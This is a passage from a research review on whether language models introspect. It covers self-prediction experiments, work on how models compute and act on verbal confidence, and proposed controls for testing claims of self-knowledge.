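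They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it further on data that included no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. We'd expect this if the model reads out its current state instead of recalling outdated facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its reply internally and then reads off the property. That would also explain why models couldn't predict the main character of a story they would write, since a story is too long to simulate in one pass. Self-prediction also had no advantage on whether a model would give in to a user's doubts. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

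Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found that Gemma 3 27B forms a confidence signal at the line break after its answer, before it processes the request to state its confidence. When they replaced the activations there on a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Activations at that point explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for the probabilities of the answer's words, so stated confidence reflects more than how probable those words were. The researchers leave open whether this process counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

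Models also act on their confidence signals. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with the option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. Adding or subtracting a "confidence direction" in Gemma 3 27B's activations moved its abstention rate between 7% and 66.5%.

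This shows that confidence influences what a model does, which is separate from how accurate the confidence is. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it answered every question. These figures imply that it would have answered roughly 60% of the skipped questions correctly. Gemma's abstentions showed no sign of drawing on privileged access to correctness beyond the two confidence measures.

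### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Predicting one's own answer and predicting whether it is correct are mostly different abilities. Suppose a model would answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. It can simulate its reply and predict that the second letter will be "y". A second model, which would answer "Canberra", can't simulate the first model's reply in this way and might predict "a", but it is in a much better position to say that "Sydney" is wrong. The first model's privileged access to its own answer doesn't extend to whether the answer is correct, because that depends on the world. Binder and colleagues note this difference, though they regard predicting one's own correctness as a variant of their task and expect introspection to help with it.

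The experiments on Gemma's activations also fit this picture. A model's confidence can come from a real internal signal, formed as the model answers, and still contain nothing that another model couldn't work out from the question and answer. Factual recall is probably an exception, because a model may have some trace of whether it retrieved a memory or guessed. That would explain the small advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found on factual questions but not in mathematics.

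Predicting a rate over many situations is yet another task, because simulating one reply doesn't tell a model its average over hundreds. Like Binder and colleagues, Blandfort and Pawar obtained large gains in predicting single responses, but they found almost no gain in predicting the same models' general tendencies.

Some disagreement remains over whether models have special insight into their own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction. The first study used explanations and the second used trained predictions, so they may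 not measure the same ability.

Researchers also dispute what a self-prediction advantage means. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model explains its own internal features better than other models do, but also that explanations improve the more similar the explaining model is to the one being explained. A model is most similar to itself, so some of the advantage may not require a special mechanism for looking inward. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes roughly this view and interprets the self-prediction results as evidence that models model themselves well, without explicit awareness of their own processing.

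### Controls for a claim of self-knowledge

A trainer who only wants accurate confidences can leave these questions aside, because a confidence that any model could have produced is just as useful to someone deciding whether to check an answer. The claim that a model has learned about *itself* needs more support:

- **An equally trained outsider.** A second model should get the same examples and targets, and each model should predict both. Otherwise a stronger predictor can look like an introspective one. Outsiders from the same model family make the test harder, since they are more similar.
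- **A predictor that sees only the question.** According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a simple linear probe on the embeddings of the input matched the models' own performance in the experiments it re-examined.
- **The same question about models in general.** If "how often would a capable AI agent get this right?" works as well, the self-report contains little about the self. The average accuracy of other models is an even stricter baseline.
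- **Room for a difference.** The models must differ by more than sampling noise on the questions in the test. Results on questions where they disagree should appear next to results on all questions, because the former alone overstate the advantage.
- **Fresh grades.** The test should use the trained model's current accuracy, as well as kinds of question and sizes of group that were not in the training data.
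- **An intervention on the internal signal.** *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to report an internal signal correctly without using that signal. Changing the signal during training reduced the problem. For confidence, the equivalent test is to alter the activations after an answer and see whether the stated number follows.

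Comparing a model with an outsider tests a different claim from altering the model's internal signal, and a model can pass one test and fail the other. Gemma's stated confidence changes with its internal signal when researchers alter that signal, but this doesn't show that Gemma judges its answers better than another model would. A model could also beat every outsider without using any internal signal, because it memorised its own record more thoroughly.
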